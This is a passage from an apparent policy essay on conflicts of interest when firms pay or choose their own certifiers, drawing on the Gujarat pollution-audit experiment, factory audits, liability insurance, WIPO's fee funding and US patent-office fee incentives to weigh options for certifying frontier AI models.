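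Penalties may also weaken over time. In 1995 Congress reduced accounting firms' liability in securities fraud cases, with the industry's support. In 2000 the Securities and Exchange Commission proposed to stop auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audited. The major firms lobbied against the plan and increased their political donations, and the final rule let them continue as long as clients disclosed what they paid. Congress passed stricter rules only after the Enron and WorldCom scandals. Moore and colleagues describe a cycle in which a scandal leads to tighter rules, and the industry works to loosen them once public anger fades. If AI catastrophes are rare, a government would have to keep its threat of penalties credible through long periods in which nothing seemed to be wrong.

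It might also hesitate to use the threat when there are few verifiers. Four major accounting firms remained after Andersen closed, and closing another would have left companies with even less choice. In a market with three AI verifiers, one revocation would remove a third of them.

Developers could still shop among honest verifiers even if the government were willing to revoke licences. Suppose three careful verifiers each have a 10% chance of wrongly passing an unsafe model, and their errors are independent. A developer that can try all three and hide the failures has a 27% chance of getting the unsafe model certified, even though no verifier has done anything that would justify revoking its licence. The government could require developers to disclose every test they commission, but Bolton and colleagues warn that issuers may still learn what a rating agency thinks through informal discussions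 before they ask for a rating.

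## The case that who chooses the certifier matters more than who pays

A developer can try several certifiers and hide the failures only because it chooses who tests its model. If a public board chose the certifier by lot, the developer could not shop around, even if it paid the whole bill. On this view, a firm may pay for its own certification as long as it cannot choose the certifier, set the fee or end the contract. Reformers have proposed such a board for credit ratings, and proposals to pool developers' money for AI assessment are based on the same idea.

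*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports on an experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Letting someone other than the audited party choose the auditor had few precedents at the time. In every market the researchers knew of, the audited party hired the auditor directly.

### How each change affects the certifier

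The certifier in the earlier example approved a doubtful model because refusing would have cost it $5 million in expected fees, while approving would have cost only $2.5 million in expected penalties. If a board assigns certifiers by lot and the developer cannot end the contract, the certifier no longer loses fees by refusing. Approval still carries the expected penalty, so the certifier refuses. A reputation for leniency also loses its value, since other developers cannot choose a lenient certifier.

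A client that sets the fee can offer more for a favourable verdict, or pay too little for the certifier to do the work properly. With a central payment pool, all certified firms pay into a fund, and a third party pays the certifiers from it. This prevents both problems if the fee is fixed in advance and covers the cost of a proper test.

But a certifier on a fixed fee earns the same whether or not it is careful. If a proper test costs $1 million and a certifier caught skipping it would lose $20 million, the certifier gains by skipping the test whenever the chance of being caught is below 5%. The developer might also offer a bribe or promise consulting work later. In the first example, anything worth more than $2.5 million would be enough.

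Back-checks, in which a second examiner repeats some of the tests, make both kinds of cheating riskier. If they raised the chance of discovery from 5% to 20%, the bribe would have to exceed $10 million. A bonus for accuracy would also encourage the certifier to be careful. So assigning certifiers by lot removes a reason for leniency without, by itself, giving them a reason to work hard.

### The Gujarat experiment

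In 1995 farmers in Gujarat went to court over industrial waste in an irrigation canal. The state's High Court required the most polluting plants to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm, which each plant hired and paid. Auditors visited in each of three seasons, measured air and water pollution, and sent their report to the plant and the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

The system had safeguards on paper. Audit teams had to be recertified every two years, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the board could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. Duflo and colleagues infer that auditors often skipped measurements. The board barely looked at the reports. According to a Harvard Kennedy School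 teaching case (2016), manufacturers complained in court that the programme was useless, but they lost in 2010, and the judges ordered the board to use the reports.

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities, during 2009 and 2010. About half, chosen at random, continued to hire their own auditors. The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each of the others and paid a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the assigned auditors' readings, at the same places in the plant and usually within a couple of weeks. The auditors knew that this might happen but not when.

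In the second year, their pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000. Late that year, the researchers sent the same colleges to some of the plants that still hired their own auditors, without warning the plants or their auditors.

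These visits showed how unreliable the ordinary audits were. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust from boiler chimneys), while the back-checks found that 59% did. Auditors reported 73% of plants as being between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, but only 19% of the back-checks fell in that range. If plants had been aiming to comply as cheaply as possible, the back-checks would have clustered there too, so auditors seem to have been inventing numbers.

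The next table gives approximate results for all eight air and water pollutants, calculated from the estimates of Duflo and colleagues.

| | Readings within the limit, according to auditors | Readings within the limit, according to back-checks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants that hired their own auditor | 84.5% | 55.7% | 28.8 points |
| Plants with an assigned auditor | 66.9% | 61.5% | 5.4 points |

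The new arrangement therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 80% but did not end them. Assigned auditors still reported 39% of plants as just below the particulate limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

In 2010, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported differently under each, so better auditors did not cause the improvement. Over the two years, firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when they were assigned to a plant than when the plant hired them. This is strong evidence that the terms of the job mattered.

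However, stopping people from making up numbers is probably easier than correcting a bias they are unaware of. In one experiment by Moore and colleagues, people favoured their client even when their fee was fixed. If an AI evaluator's errors came from this kind of bias, random assignment might achieve less than it did in Gujarat.

Pollution also fell at the plants with assigned auditors, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. J-PAL, the research network that ran the experiment, puts the reduction at 28% in its case study *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group contributed to the result, and when the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the estimated reduction shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less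 than three percentage points, an increase that could have been due to chance.

The dirtiest plants seem to have made most of the pollution cuts, and they had the most to fear from an honest report. Closure warnings and orders to cut off a plant's utilities made up over 70% of the board's responses to readings more than ten times the limit, but under 10% of its responses to readings less than 1.5 times the limit. Honest certification may change little if the authorities don't act on it.

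Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300. They measured its effects for only two years and warn that the results might weaken if the back-checkers began to collude with the auditors.

### What the experiment could not separate

Each plant in the new system got the whole package, because the sample was too small to test the parts separately. Duflo and colleagues also doubted that some parts would work alone. For example, back-checks would do little if plants could still choose auditors known for leniency.

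Supervision and bonuses probably helped in their own right, though the evidence is indirect. When the accuracy bonuses began, the pollution that assigned auditors reported rose sharply, by about 0.26 standard deviations, with no similar rise among the other auditors. Audit firms that had recently had a back-check at an ordinary plant also seemed to report more accurately at those plants afterwards. It is unclear how much random assignment would have achieved without supervision and bonuses.

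The experiment also changed who paid the auditors, because the money in the pool was raised for the study and did not come from the plants. The result could therefore also support the view that payment itself is the problem. It shows that a certifier can become much more honest when the firm neither chooses nor pays it, but not that payment by the firm would have been harmless.

Gujarat later adopted a system closer to the third view. The board approved the reform in 2012 but needed the High Court's permission, and the new rules took effect in January 2015. According to J-PAL, software now assigns auditors to plants at random, so neither the auditors nor the board can influence the assignments, and the plants pay a fixed charge.

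Gujarat did not keep the back-checks. *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief from 3ie, which supported the study, reports that as of 2019 officials were still reading the audit reports themselves rather than sending anyone to repeat the measurements. It suggests that a lack of staff or money, or the influence of existing auditors, might explain this. Auditors in Gujarat therefore have less reason to please a plant than they once did, but may not have much more reason to measure its pollution carefully. The 80% reduction in false reports came from a system with back-checks, so it is not evidence that the state's version works as well.

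Two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, considered similar schemes but continued to let firms certify their own compliance. They had no outside auditors to assign, whereas Gujarat had used them since the 1990s. 3ie considers this one reason the model spread slowly. In August 2025, however, India's government issued national environmental audit rules that also assign registered auditors at random, according to Vision IAS's *Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025* (2025).

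### When the buyer decides who pays

Evidence from factory inspections suggests that payment may matter a little even if the payer has few other powers. Clothing, toy and electronics brands often send auditors to their suppliers' factories to look for child labour, blocked fire exits, unpaid wages and other abuses. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) studied 16,795 of these audits that one large auditing company carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. The brands nearly always decided which factories to audit and whether the factory or the brand would pay.

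Auditors reported 8% fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid, about 5.9 per audit instead of 6.5. The researchers compared audits of the same factory, so permanent differences between factories cannot explain the gap. Interviews suggested that brands did not base their decision about who paid on a factory's record. But brands that pay for audits may care more about the results, and auditors may have noticed this. Nobody repeated the inspections, so the higher count was not necessarily more accurate.

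The effect is much smaller than in Gujarat, where the plants controlled the whole arrangement. The two studies measure different things, but the contrast is roughly what we would expect if the third view is right. The smaller effect still counts against a strict version of that view, in which the source of the money makes no difference.

Short and colleagues also found that the choice of individual auditors mattered about as much as who paid. All-male teams reported 5% to 7% fewer violations than mixed or all-female teams. A team whose best-trained member had taken nine of the company's courses would report about one more violation than a team whose best-trained member had taken two, a larger difference than the one associated with payment. Teams that included someone who had inspected the factory before reported 4% fewer violations. A board that assigned certifiers at random but ignored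 their training could easily lose more accuracy than it gained.

### Making the verifier pay for its mistakes

Weil would require AI developers to buy liability insurance and leave the insurers to judge how dangerous each developer is. Developers would still choose and pay their insurers. They could look for the cheapest policy, but an insurer that ignored a danger to win a developer's business would have to pay the resulting claims. The insurer could hire an outside evaluator, who would then work for a company that loses money if the evaluation is wrong.

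Underwriters Laboratories began this way in 1894, as the Underwriters' Electrical Bureau, when electricity was new and fire insurers needed someone to assess its dangers honestly. Now that manufacturers pay for its tests, Weil considers it a poor model for frontier AI, which may harm people who aren't its customers. He prefers the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. American car insurers fund it to rate cars on how well they avoid hitting pedestrians, because the insurers pay when a customer injures someone else.

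The government's task would also be easier than supervising licensed verifiers. It would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay claims, as it already does for other kinds of insurance, but it would not need to judge whether a model was safe. Policies would run for a year and cover a developer's whole business, and the insurer would reassess the risk after a major change such as a new frontier training run.

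The scheme works less well for the largest disasters. Suppose, with invented figures, that an AI system has one chance in 1,000 each year of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $1 billion a year. An insurer with $10 billion to lose would go bankrupt long before it paid for all the damage, so its expected loss is only $10 million a year. Competition would push the premium towards the smaller figure, so the developer would have little financial reason to reduce the risk.

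Weil accepts that, for extreme catastrophes, an insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor. He would make insurers disclose their risk assessments and hold them liable for false ones, and he would keep public oversight of the dangers that premiums don't reflect. He also suggests making every frontier developer pay a share of the cost of any catastrophe that one of them causes, as American law does with nuclear reactor operators.

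His other reply is that the same precautions often prevent both small and large disasters. A developer that secures its models against theft and contains them during tests will have fewer ordinary claims and a lower risk of catastrophe. He cites the breach of Hugging Face, an AI company, during OpenAI's tests in July 2026, when weakened safeguards and poor containment led to damage, and similar failures might one day do far more. This seems right for security and containment, but less so for a model that could help terrorists produce a toxin. Such a model might generate no claims until someone used it successfully. Insurance could therefore replace paid certification for many ordinary harms, but not for the rare and extreme ones that make people want to certify frontier models.

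### Who runs the pool?

Assigning certifiers by lot requires enough competent certifiers. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms took part in the first year of the experiment, and more of them wanted the assigned work than the researchers could use. Perhaps only a handful of organisations can test a frontier AI model, and they may have different expertise. A lottery could assign cybersecurity experts to judge whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon. The board could keep a separate list for each speciality, but some lists might have only one or two names.

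That would not restore the developer's power to choose, so much of the benefit would remain. But the board would find it hard to drop a careless certifier if it had nobody else to send. Certifiers would know this, so the threat of removal from the list would have less effect.

Specialist knowledge is also lost when certifiers change often, because a certifier needs time to learn a developer's systems, just as a financial auditor does to learn a client's books. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year in such cases. The finding that returning factory inspectors report 4% fewer violations is a reason not to make the period too long, although the effect is small. A fixed term of a few years that neither side could shorten or renew might be a reasonable compromise.

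Under a lottery with a fixed fee, careful certifiers get no more work than careless ones. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more even in Gujarat's ordinary market, and random assignment would remove that reward. Bonuses could replace it if the board had a good measure of accuracy. In Gujarat, a second team could check accuracy by measuring the same pollutant at the same outlet. But two careful evaluators may disagree about whether an AI model is safe, so a bonus for matching the back-check would encourage certifiers to guess what the other evaluator would say.

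The most serious objection is that firms could try to capture the body that runs the pool. Firms that can no longer pressure individual certifiers have more reason to lobby the body's officials. Software can prevent favouritism in a single assignment, but officials could still admit lenient certifiers to the list, set the fee too low for proper tests or abandon back-checks, as happened in Gujarat.

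India's new environmental audit system shows how much power a body that selects auditors can have. The National Productivity Council, an autonomous body under the Ministry of Commerce and Industry, will set the eligibility criteria for environmental auditors, examine and register them, and monitor their work, according to Deccan Chronicle's *National Productivity Council To Act As Designated Agency For Environment Audit*. A ministry responsible for promoting industry may not want strict auditors. Hindustan Times' *Indian govt amends environmental guidelines to slash industrial red tape* reports that some environmentalists fear using private auditors will give industry free rein. *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, an analysis by the legal blog Law and Other Things, argues that gaps in transparency and in how authority is allocated could undermine the auditors' credibility.

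A board that assigned AI certifiers might face similar pressure from a government that wanted its own developers to succeed. If the board admitted only lenient certifiers, developers would get the verdicts they wanted without having to seek out a lenient certifier themselves. Publishing the admission criteria and the results of back-checks would make this easier to detect, but someone outside the board would still need the expertise to understand them.

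## Does fee income free an agency from its member states? The record of WIPO

WIPO gets about 96% of its income from fees, so it is a good test of the claim that fees make an agency independent of governments. Its member states have argued over fees and spending for more than twenty years, and the outcomes show what governments can still do to an agency that hardly depends on their dues. These outcomes are weaker evidence on whether fees make an agency lenient, because WIPO mostly processes applications for rights that other offices grant or refuse.

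### What WIPO sells

WIPO runs four fee-earning systems under different treaties. The largest, under the Patent Cooperation Treaty (PCT), lets an inventor seek patents in many countries with one application. The Madrid system does something similar for trademarks, and the Hague system for industrial designs, such as the shape of a chair. The Lisbon system protects names that tie a product to its place of origin, such as tequila.

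Suppose a company with a new battery may want patents in ten countries. It files one international application, usually through its national patent office, and pays a filing fee that the office forwards to WIPO. For a separate fee, a patent office approved by the PCT's members searches for earlier inventions and gives an opinion on whether the battery seems patentable. WIPO checks the formalities, arranges translations and publishes the application. The company normally has 30 months from its first filing to decide where to continue. It then pays the national or regional office for each country it chooses. That office, not WIPO, decides whether to grant a patent. Some of these offices may have financial reasons to grant patents, but WIPO's filing fee is the same whatever they decide.

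WIPO charges CHF 15 for each page of an application beyond the 30th. Its *Program of Work and Budget for 2026/27* forecasts 560,100 applications and CHF 717.7 million in PCT fees over the two years. That is about CHF 1,300 per application, while WIPO puts the cost of processing one at CHF 565. More than half of the fee is therefore available for other purposes.

WIPO has a reason to want more applications, though not to approve weak inventions. Companies can apply directly to each national office instead, so WIPO cannot assume they will keep using its system. It lists a fall in filings among its main risks and plans to respond with marketing and simpler procedures. One budget item, worth CHF 24.6 million, covers both marketing to increase revenue and better customer service.

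### Who pays for what

WIPO expects income of CHF 945 million in 2026–27 and has budgeted spending of CHF 885.1 million. Accounting adjustments, such as those for depreciation and future staff benefits, reduce the expected surplus to CHF 7.6 million. Member states' assessed contributions come to CHF 35.2 million, or 3.7% of income.

WIPO keeps separate accounts for each "union", meaning the states that have joined a particular treaty. Six older treaties, including the Berne Convention on copyright, earn no fees and share the states' contributions. The table gives the expected accounts in millions of Swiss francs. The last column is lower than the other columns imply because it includes accounting adjustments.

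| Union | Income | Cost of its own work | Share of common costs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCT (patents) | 719.7 | 356.6 | 260.0 | +66.6 |
| Madrid (trademarks) | 171.2 | 142.1 | 20.8 | −1.4 |
| Hague (designs) | 17.4 | 37.2 | 0 | −22.0 |
| Lisbon (names of origin) | 0.6 | 3.7 | 0 | −3.3 |
| Unions financed by dues | 36.2 | 64.7 | 0 | −32.4 |
| Total | 945.0 | 604.3 | 280.9 | +7.6 |

Patent applicants' fees therefore support almost everything else WIPO does. WIPO divides common costs among its unions by "capacity to pay". A union contributes only if its reserves are above their target, and the amount depends on how far its income exceeds the cost of its own work, so the PCT union pays 93% of the common costs. WIPO also aims to hold CHF 232.8 million in reserve across all the unions, enough for about six months of spending.

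WIPO classes CHF 207 million of its spending, or 23.4%, as development expenditure, which goes to poorer countries. That is nearly six times what all its member states together pay in dues.

### The fee rise that states refused

The companies that pay WIPO have no vote on its fees or its budget. A committee of 53 member states examines each two-year budget, which then goes for approval to the Assemblies, made up of all members of the relevant treaties. Member states also choose the Director General. *At WIPO, A Singular Explanation Of A ‘Non-Unitary’ Budget* (Saez, 2015) reports that Francis Gurry, then Director General, told member states that WIPO did not have to ask them for most of its revenue, but that its authority to spend the money came from their approval of the budget.

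Under the text of the PCT that WIPO publishes, fees should normally cover the cost of running the treaty. If a year ends in deficit and WIPO has no other way to cover it, the member states must pay. The Assembly sets each state's share, taking into account how many applications came from it. The countries whose companies use the system most therefore have a reason to keep it solvent and to watch how it spends.

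Member states' control over fees became clear in 2004, when a proposed increase failed. Companies were filing fewer applications than WIPO had forecast, and it expected a shortfall of CHF 70 million for 2004–05. The secretariat proposed raising the filing fee by 12%, from CHF 1,400 to CHF 1,570. The United States, Japan and South Korea opposed this, and two associations of intellectual property lawyers and users wanted to postpone the decision (Scherer, 2004, *WIPO Proposal for PCT Fee Increase rejected*). Many developing countries supported the increase. It would have cost them little, since even China sent only about 1,000 applications a year, compared with 45,000 from the United States. Many also feared that WIPO would cut its technical assistance if the fee did not rise.

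The opponents of the increase may have had good reasons. The secretariat had justified it in a two-page document, and had told developed countries a few weeks earlier that it was not planning one. About half of WIPO's spending went on staff, and delegates from both rich and poor countries privately called the organisation lavish. An agency that could set its own fees might have avoided having to answer these criticisms.

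It is hard for one state to cut an agency's fees because other members must agree, and the same requirement kept WIPO from raising its fees when it ran short of money. Since then, WIPO's fee income seems to have grown mainly because applications increased, from just over 100,000 in 2001 to 273,900 in 2024. The average PCT income per application is still below the CHF 1,400 that WIPO charged in 2004, probably in part because of discounts for electronic filing.

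### The quarrel over Lisbon

In 2015 the members of the Lisbon system adopted a new version of their treaty, the Geneva Act. The United States had not joined the system, so it could attend the negotiations but not vote. It considered the treaty harmful to its trade and objected that American patent applicants were subsidising it. That October it proposed that WIPO stop spending PCT money on Lisbon unless the PCT's own members agreed. Switzerland, France, Mexico, Uganda and several others opposed the change, and the matter stayed open while members negotiated the 2016–17 budget.

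Two years later the United States made its approval of the next budget conditional. *US Firm On WIPO Budget Demands* (Saez, 2017) reports three conditions: the Lisbon Union had to deal with its deficit, members had to keep discussing how WIPO divided its costs, and no money could be set aside for treaty conferences without the consent of the whole membership. The deficit was about CHF 1.5 million, while WIPO expected to earn more than CHF 800 million over the following two years. The Swiss delegate replied that activities such as training, awareness-raising and work on international rules made no profit, and that only sharing income between unions guaranteed their funding.

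Members reached a compromise on the last day of the meeting. They agreed that a union with a deficit should address it, and that WIPO would cover any remaining gap from the reserves of the dues-financed unions before drawing on those of the other fee-earning unions. The union in deficit would repay the money when it could. *WIPO Delegates Agree On Budget For 2 Years* (Saez, 2017) reports that any treaty conference WIPO funded in the next two years would also be open to the full participation of all members. The United States therefore won part of what it wanted without withholding money, by refusing to agree to a budget that its companies had already largely financed.

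The text of the PCT gives the American case some support. Under it, each union should contribute to common costs in proportion to its interest in them, which is hard to reconcile with dividing costs by capacity to pay. But the size of the losses does not seem to be the main objection. The Hague system, which the United States has joined, is expected to run a deficit nearly seven times Lisbon's, yet the United States has complained mainly about Lisbon.

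Holding up WIPO's budget also gives a member state only limited leverage. If members fail to adopt a PCT budget in time, the treaty keeps it at the previous year's level, and companies go on paying fees. A state can therefore delay new spending but cannot shut the organisation down. The dispute has continued, and the division of costs between unions was on the budget committee's agenda again in June 2026.

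### The 2025 budget

The United States asked WIPO to remove every reference to the UN's Sustainable Development Goals from the 2026–27 budget, lower its forecasts and budget for the Lisbon System, and drop a proposed Development Acceleration Fund. The budget committee could not agree and sent all three requests to the Assemblies, according to WIPO's *List of Decisions Adopted by the Program and Budget Committee* (2025).

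The United States seems to have had a point about Lisbon's forecasts. WIPO assumed 80 applications a year, although the latest annual figure in its draft was 23. This made little difference to the budget, since WIPO expects only CHF 250,000 from Lisbon fees over two years. The European Union took the other side. Many of its members have valuable regional names to protect, and in a statement for the Assemblies, the Council of the EU (2025) supported efforts to strengthen the Lisbon treaties.

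The argument about development was broader. American delegates said WIPO's mandate was to promote intellectual property protection, not to carry out development work. Brazil, Egypt, Mexico and several developed countries answered that a UN agency could rightly refer to the UN's goals. The Assemblies kept the references and the new fund, according to South Centre's *Building Up a Balanced Global Intellectual Property System* (2025). They renamed the fund the "Innovation, Creativity and Development Acceleration Program" and told the secretariat to write criteria for its projects and report on them. WIPO has set aside CHF 3.1 million for it.

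The United States then "disassociated" itself from the consensus, in the words of USPTO's *Report on the 2025 WIPO Assemblies* (2025), but the budget still passed. The United States had held up the 2017 budget until it obtained concessions. In 2025 the other members approved most of what it opposed, and they could do so without worrying much about its dues.

Another dispute concerned funding for the Indigenous peoples and local communities who attend WIPO's talks on traditional knowledge and genetic resources as observers. A voluntary fund helps pay for their attendance, and Colombia, Ecuador and Mexico led a proposal to use WIPO's regular budget if that fund ran out. According to Izquierdo's *No Breakthroughs at WIPO*, they withdrew the proposal in June 2025 because there was no consensus and some states were wary of setting a precedent. Money was probably not the obstacle, since WIPO was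 expecting a surplus. WIPO itself hardly depends on donors, but the observers still rely on them to help pay for attendance.

### Do the payers control WIPO?

In 2004, several delegations thought WIPO's dependence on PCT fees made it behave as if it served a private constituency rather than its member states. WIPO still uses some of the language of a business, calling applicants customers and planning better "key account management" for users of the Madrid system.

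Developing countries worry that an organisation paid per application may promote patents even where fewer or weaker ones would suit a poor country better. In 2007 WIPO's members adopted the Development Agenda, a set of 45 recommendations meant to give development more weight in its work. South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, still calls for stronger implementation, but it mainly criticises how states share power within WIPO. The distribution of seats on the budget committee has not changed since 2007, and South Centre argues that Africa, Asia and the Pacific, and Latin America have too few.

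Patent applicants have objected to paying for other people's programmes. In 2004 the American Intellectual Property Law Association accepted that some PCT income could support development, but said there were limits to how much applicants should have to pay. The head of the US patent office told the association's members that less than a third of their PCT fees went on running the PCT. A Latin American delegate answered the industry's complaints by saying that paying for a service did not give companies the right to define WIPO's activities.

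WIPO plans to raise development spending by 13% from the CHF 183 million in its 2024–25 budget, even though it expects its income to fall by about 3%. If the companies that pay its fees controlled the budget, we would expect lower fees and little development spending, so this is good evidence that they do not decide how WIPO spends their money. It also helps explain why many developing countries defend the present arrangement, since fees from rich countries' companies pay for assistance that those countries' governments might not fund themselves. In 2025 Pakistan, speaking for the Asia and Pacific group, welcomed the extra money for development projects, according to WIPO.

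The development figure is less informative about whether WIPO favours rights holders. It covers work for developing countries and countries moving to a market economy, provided WIPO offers no equivalent to developed countries. A project can meet this definition whether it strengthens intellectual property rights or limits them. The budget reserves only CHF 4.5 million for specific Development Agenda projects. One would tackle online copyright piracy in Africa, which might help foreign film studios as well as African musicians. Another would help African universities use text and data mining in their research.

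In May 2024, WIPO's members adopted a treaty on genetic resources that would make patent applicants disclose where they obtained the genetic resources or traditional knowledge on which an invention is based. Many applicants, whose fees fund WIPO, would rather not have this duty, but fee income did not prevent member states from agreeing to it. In 2025, however, members could not agree on whether the working group of the Patent Cooperation Treaty (PCT) should consider changing the PCT's rules to fit the new treaty, and the group has been suspended indefinitely since. The United States had insisted that the PCT must not add such requirements. By October 2025, only two states had ratified the genetic resources treaty.

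Companies therefore seem to influence WIPO mainly through their governments. Observers widely attributed a cut in PCT fees in 1997 to industry pressure on governments, and the American position in 2004 was close to the industry's. A single company would have much less effect by taking its business elsewhere. WIPO says it serves hundreds of thousands of innovators and creators each year, so its fee income is spread across many payers.

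Applications are more concentrated by country, but the governments of the main applicant countries often want different things. By 2016 China had become the third-largest source of PCT applications, after the United States and Japan. In the 2025 budget talks, China pressed for more languages and more detail on how WIPO moves money between departments, while the United States wanted less attention to development. If one country's companies supplied most of the fee income, they would have more influence over WIPO.

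### What happens when a state does not pay

At the end of April 2026, the United States had not paid its contributions to WIPO for 2025 or 2026. It owed CHF 2.28 million, a third of all arrears listed in WIPO's *Status of the Payment of Contributions as at April 30, 2026* (2026). One year of US dues is about 0.24% of WIPO's average yearly income. At the UN, by contrast, unpaid US dues made up most of the arrears behind the recent cash crisis.

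Member states together owed WIPO CHF 6.9 million, equal to 39% of the dues billed for the year. Some were probably just late, such as Japan and China, which owed only their 2026 contributions and may have paid since. Arrears of that size would be serious for an organisation that depended on dues, but at WIPO they were about 1.5% of a year's income. If dues had to cover the whole budget and each state's share stayed the same, the United States would owe about CHF 31 million a year instead of CHF 1.1 million, and it could do far more damage by paying late.

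WIPO has this protection because American companies want its service and pay for it themselves. The US government could cut off their fees only by leaving the PCT or making it harder to use, and its own inventors would then lose a convenient way to seek patents abroad. An AI certifier would have similar protection only if developers needed its certificates as much as inventors need the PCT.

Even then, the certifier's members could vote against it. WIPO's fee income let it ignore unpaid dues, but WIPO still did not get a fee rise in 2004 and was not free to pay for Indigenous observers in 2025. A certifier under the same rules could survive if the United States or China stopped paying dues, but their votes might still keep its fees too low for proper tests or stop it from spending money on a test they did not want.

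## Do fee-funded public offices approve too readily? Patents and medicines

The national and regional patent offices that decide on applications filed through WIPO often earn more from a grant than from a refusal. Medicines regulators may also depend on yearly fees from the products they approve. But neither kind of office has a direct competitor. An inventor refused by the US patent office cannot get a US patent from a more lenient office, and a company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). So if these offices approve too readily, certification shopping cannot be the reason.

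### How grants pay for examinations

Frakes and Wasserman (2013), in *Does Agency Funding Affect Decisionmaking?*, put the average cost of examining a US patent application in 2011 at about $3,600. The US Patent and Trademark Office charged applicants much less up front and recovered the rest from those who succeeded.

| Fee in 2011 | Large company | Small applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Filing, search and examination | $1,090 | $545 |
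| Issue fee, on grant | $1,510 | $755 |
| Renewal after 3½ years | $980 | $490 |
| Renewal after 7½ years | $2,480 | $1,240 |
| Renewal after 11½ years | $4,110 | $2,055 |
| Total | $10,170 | $5,085 |

A refused application from a large company therefore left the office about $2,500 short. A granted one almost exactly covered the cost of its examination once the company had paid the first renewal fee. A small applicant's patent did not cover that cost until the last renewal, more than eleven years after the grant.

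Between 1983 and 2010, owners renewed an average of about 85% of patents at the first renewal date, 63% at the second and 44% at the third. At those rates, a grant to a large company was worth about $5,700 in later fees, and a grant to a small applicant about half as much. Collecting these fees costs very little, so nearly all the money pays for other work, mainly examining new applications.

The office might still ignore the incentive. Examiners work fairly independently and don't receive the fees themselves, and Congress decides each year how much of the income the office may spend.

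### A natural experiment in 1991

Until 1991, fees covered about half of the US patent office's spending. Congress then raised the fees by roughly 70% and required the office to fund itself almost entirely from them. Frakes and Wasserman used this change as a natural experiment, an event outside their control that let them compare groups almost as if they had run a trial.

Frakes and Wasserman compared how grant rates changed after the 1991 reform in fields of technology where owners usually renew their patents and in fields where they often don't. A before-and-after comparison alone would prove little, since the quality of applications may have changed too. Before the reform, owners renewed about 94% of semiconductor patents at the first renewal date but only 62% of patents on amusement devices. If, for example, the grant rate then rose from 70% to 74% for semiconductors and fell from 70%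 to 68% for amusement devices, the estimated effect of the reform would be the difference between the two changes, or six percentage points. This method removes the effect of anything that changed both grant rates equally.

The real data covered 37 fields up to 2010, with an average grant rate of about 70%. After the reform, the grant rate in a field where 90% of owners renewed their patents rose by 5.9 percentage points relative to a field where 80% did. The rate in the quarter of fields with the highest renewal rates rose by 6.8 points relative to the quarter with the lowest. The rate for large companies rose by 6.4 points relative to small applicants. Congress had halved small applicants' fees to help them, but the discount also made their patents less valuable to the office and may have kept some of these applicants from getting a patent.

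The bias was stronger when the office was short of money. Frakes and Wasserman estimated its financial position each year from the expected fees from existing patents and the cost of clearing the backlog. When it worsened by about a quarter, the gap between fields with 90% and 80% renewal rates widened by 2.9 points. This suggests that officials wanted enough money to do their work, rather than the largest possible budget. If so, an office with ample reserves should show less of this bias.

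Until 2003 Congress also withheld part of the fee income, including $304 million of the fees collected in 2002. The bias was weaker in those years, as we would expect if officials gained less from each extra dollar. However, those years overlapped with the years when the office had ample money. When Frakes and Wasserman tested both explanations together, the effect of a money shortage was no longer statistically significant for high-renewal fields, but it was significant for large companies.

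Another weakness is that the bias took several years to appear. Frakes and Wasserman think the office was not short of money at first because it began to receive the large final renewal fees between 1992 and 1995. That fits their theory, but the delay leaves room for other causes. In the mid-1990s, courts allowed more software patents, and a trade agreement changed how long patents last. The results barely changed when Frakes and Wasserman left out the fields most affected by the court decisions or allowed for the new patent terms. They also found no sign that large companies had begun to file fewer but better applications.

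The study is therefore good evidence that fees influenced which patents the office granted. It is weaker evidence of how many bad patents resulted, because it compares groups of applications rather than re-examining individual inventions. *Does the U.S. Patent and Trademark Office Grant Too Many Bad Patents?*, a later article by Frakes and Wasserman, still described policymakers as trying to improve patent quality "in the dark".

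The obvious remedy is to charge the full cost of an examination at the start. Frakes and Wasserman suggest higher examination fees, with subsidies for small inventors who could not afford them. Congress gave the office the power to set its own fees in 2011, but Frakes and Wasserman doubt that this is enough to remove the incentive. The office might still prefer to keep the initial fee low to attract more applicants.

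### Too little time to refuse

A patent office may also grant too easily for reasons unrelated to fees. Frakes and Wasserman cite an estimate that US examiners spent an average of only 18 hours on each application. The law requires examiners to justify refusing a patent, so an examiner who runs out of time may have little choice but to grant it. Critics also blamed pay and targets that rewarded quick grants.

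More experienced examiners also seem to grant more patents, according to work by Mark Lemley and Bhaven Sampat discussed in Written Description (2014), a blog about patent research. Some of their results suggest that this is not just because lenient examiners stay longer. Frakes and Wasserman (2016) found that the year an examiner joined the office had a lasting effect on how many patents she granted, and linked this to the conditions each year's recruits met when they started.

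These explanations are compatible with the fee-based one. An office that loses money on every examination can't easily give its examiners more time, so low initial fees could lead to more grants even if nobody at the office thought about renewals. A tax-funded office with a tight budget would have the same problem. But a general lack of time does not easily explain why grants shifted towards large companies and fields with high renewal rates after 1991, a shift that the fee incentive predicts.

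### Europe's shared renewal fees

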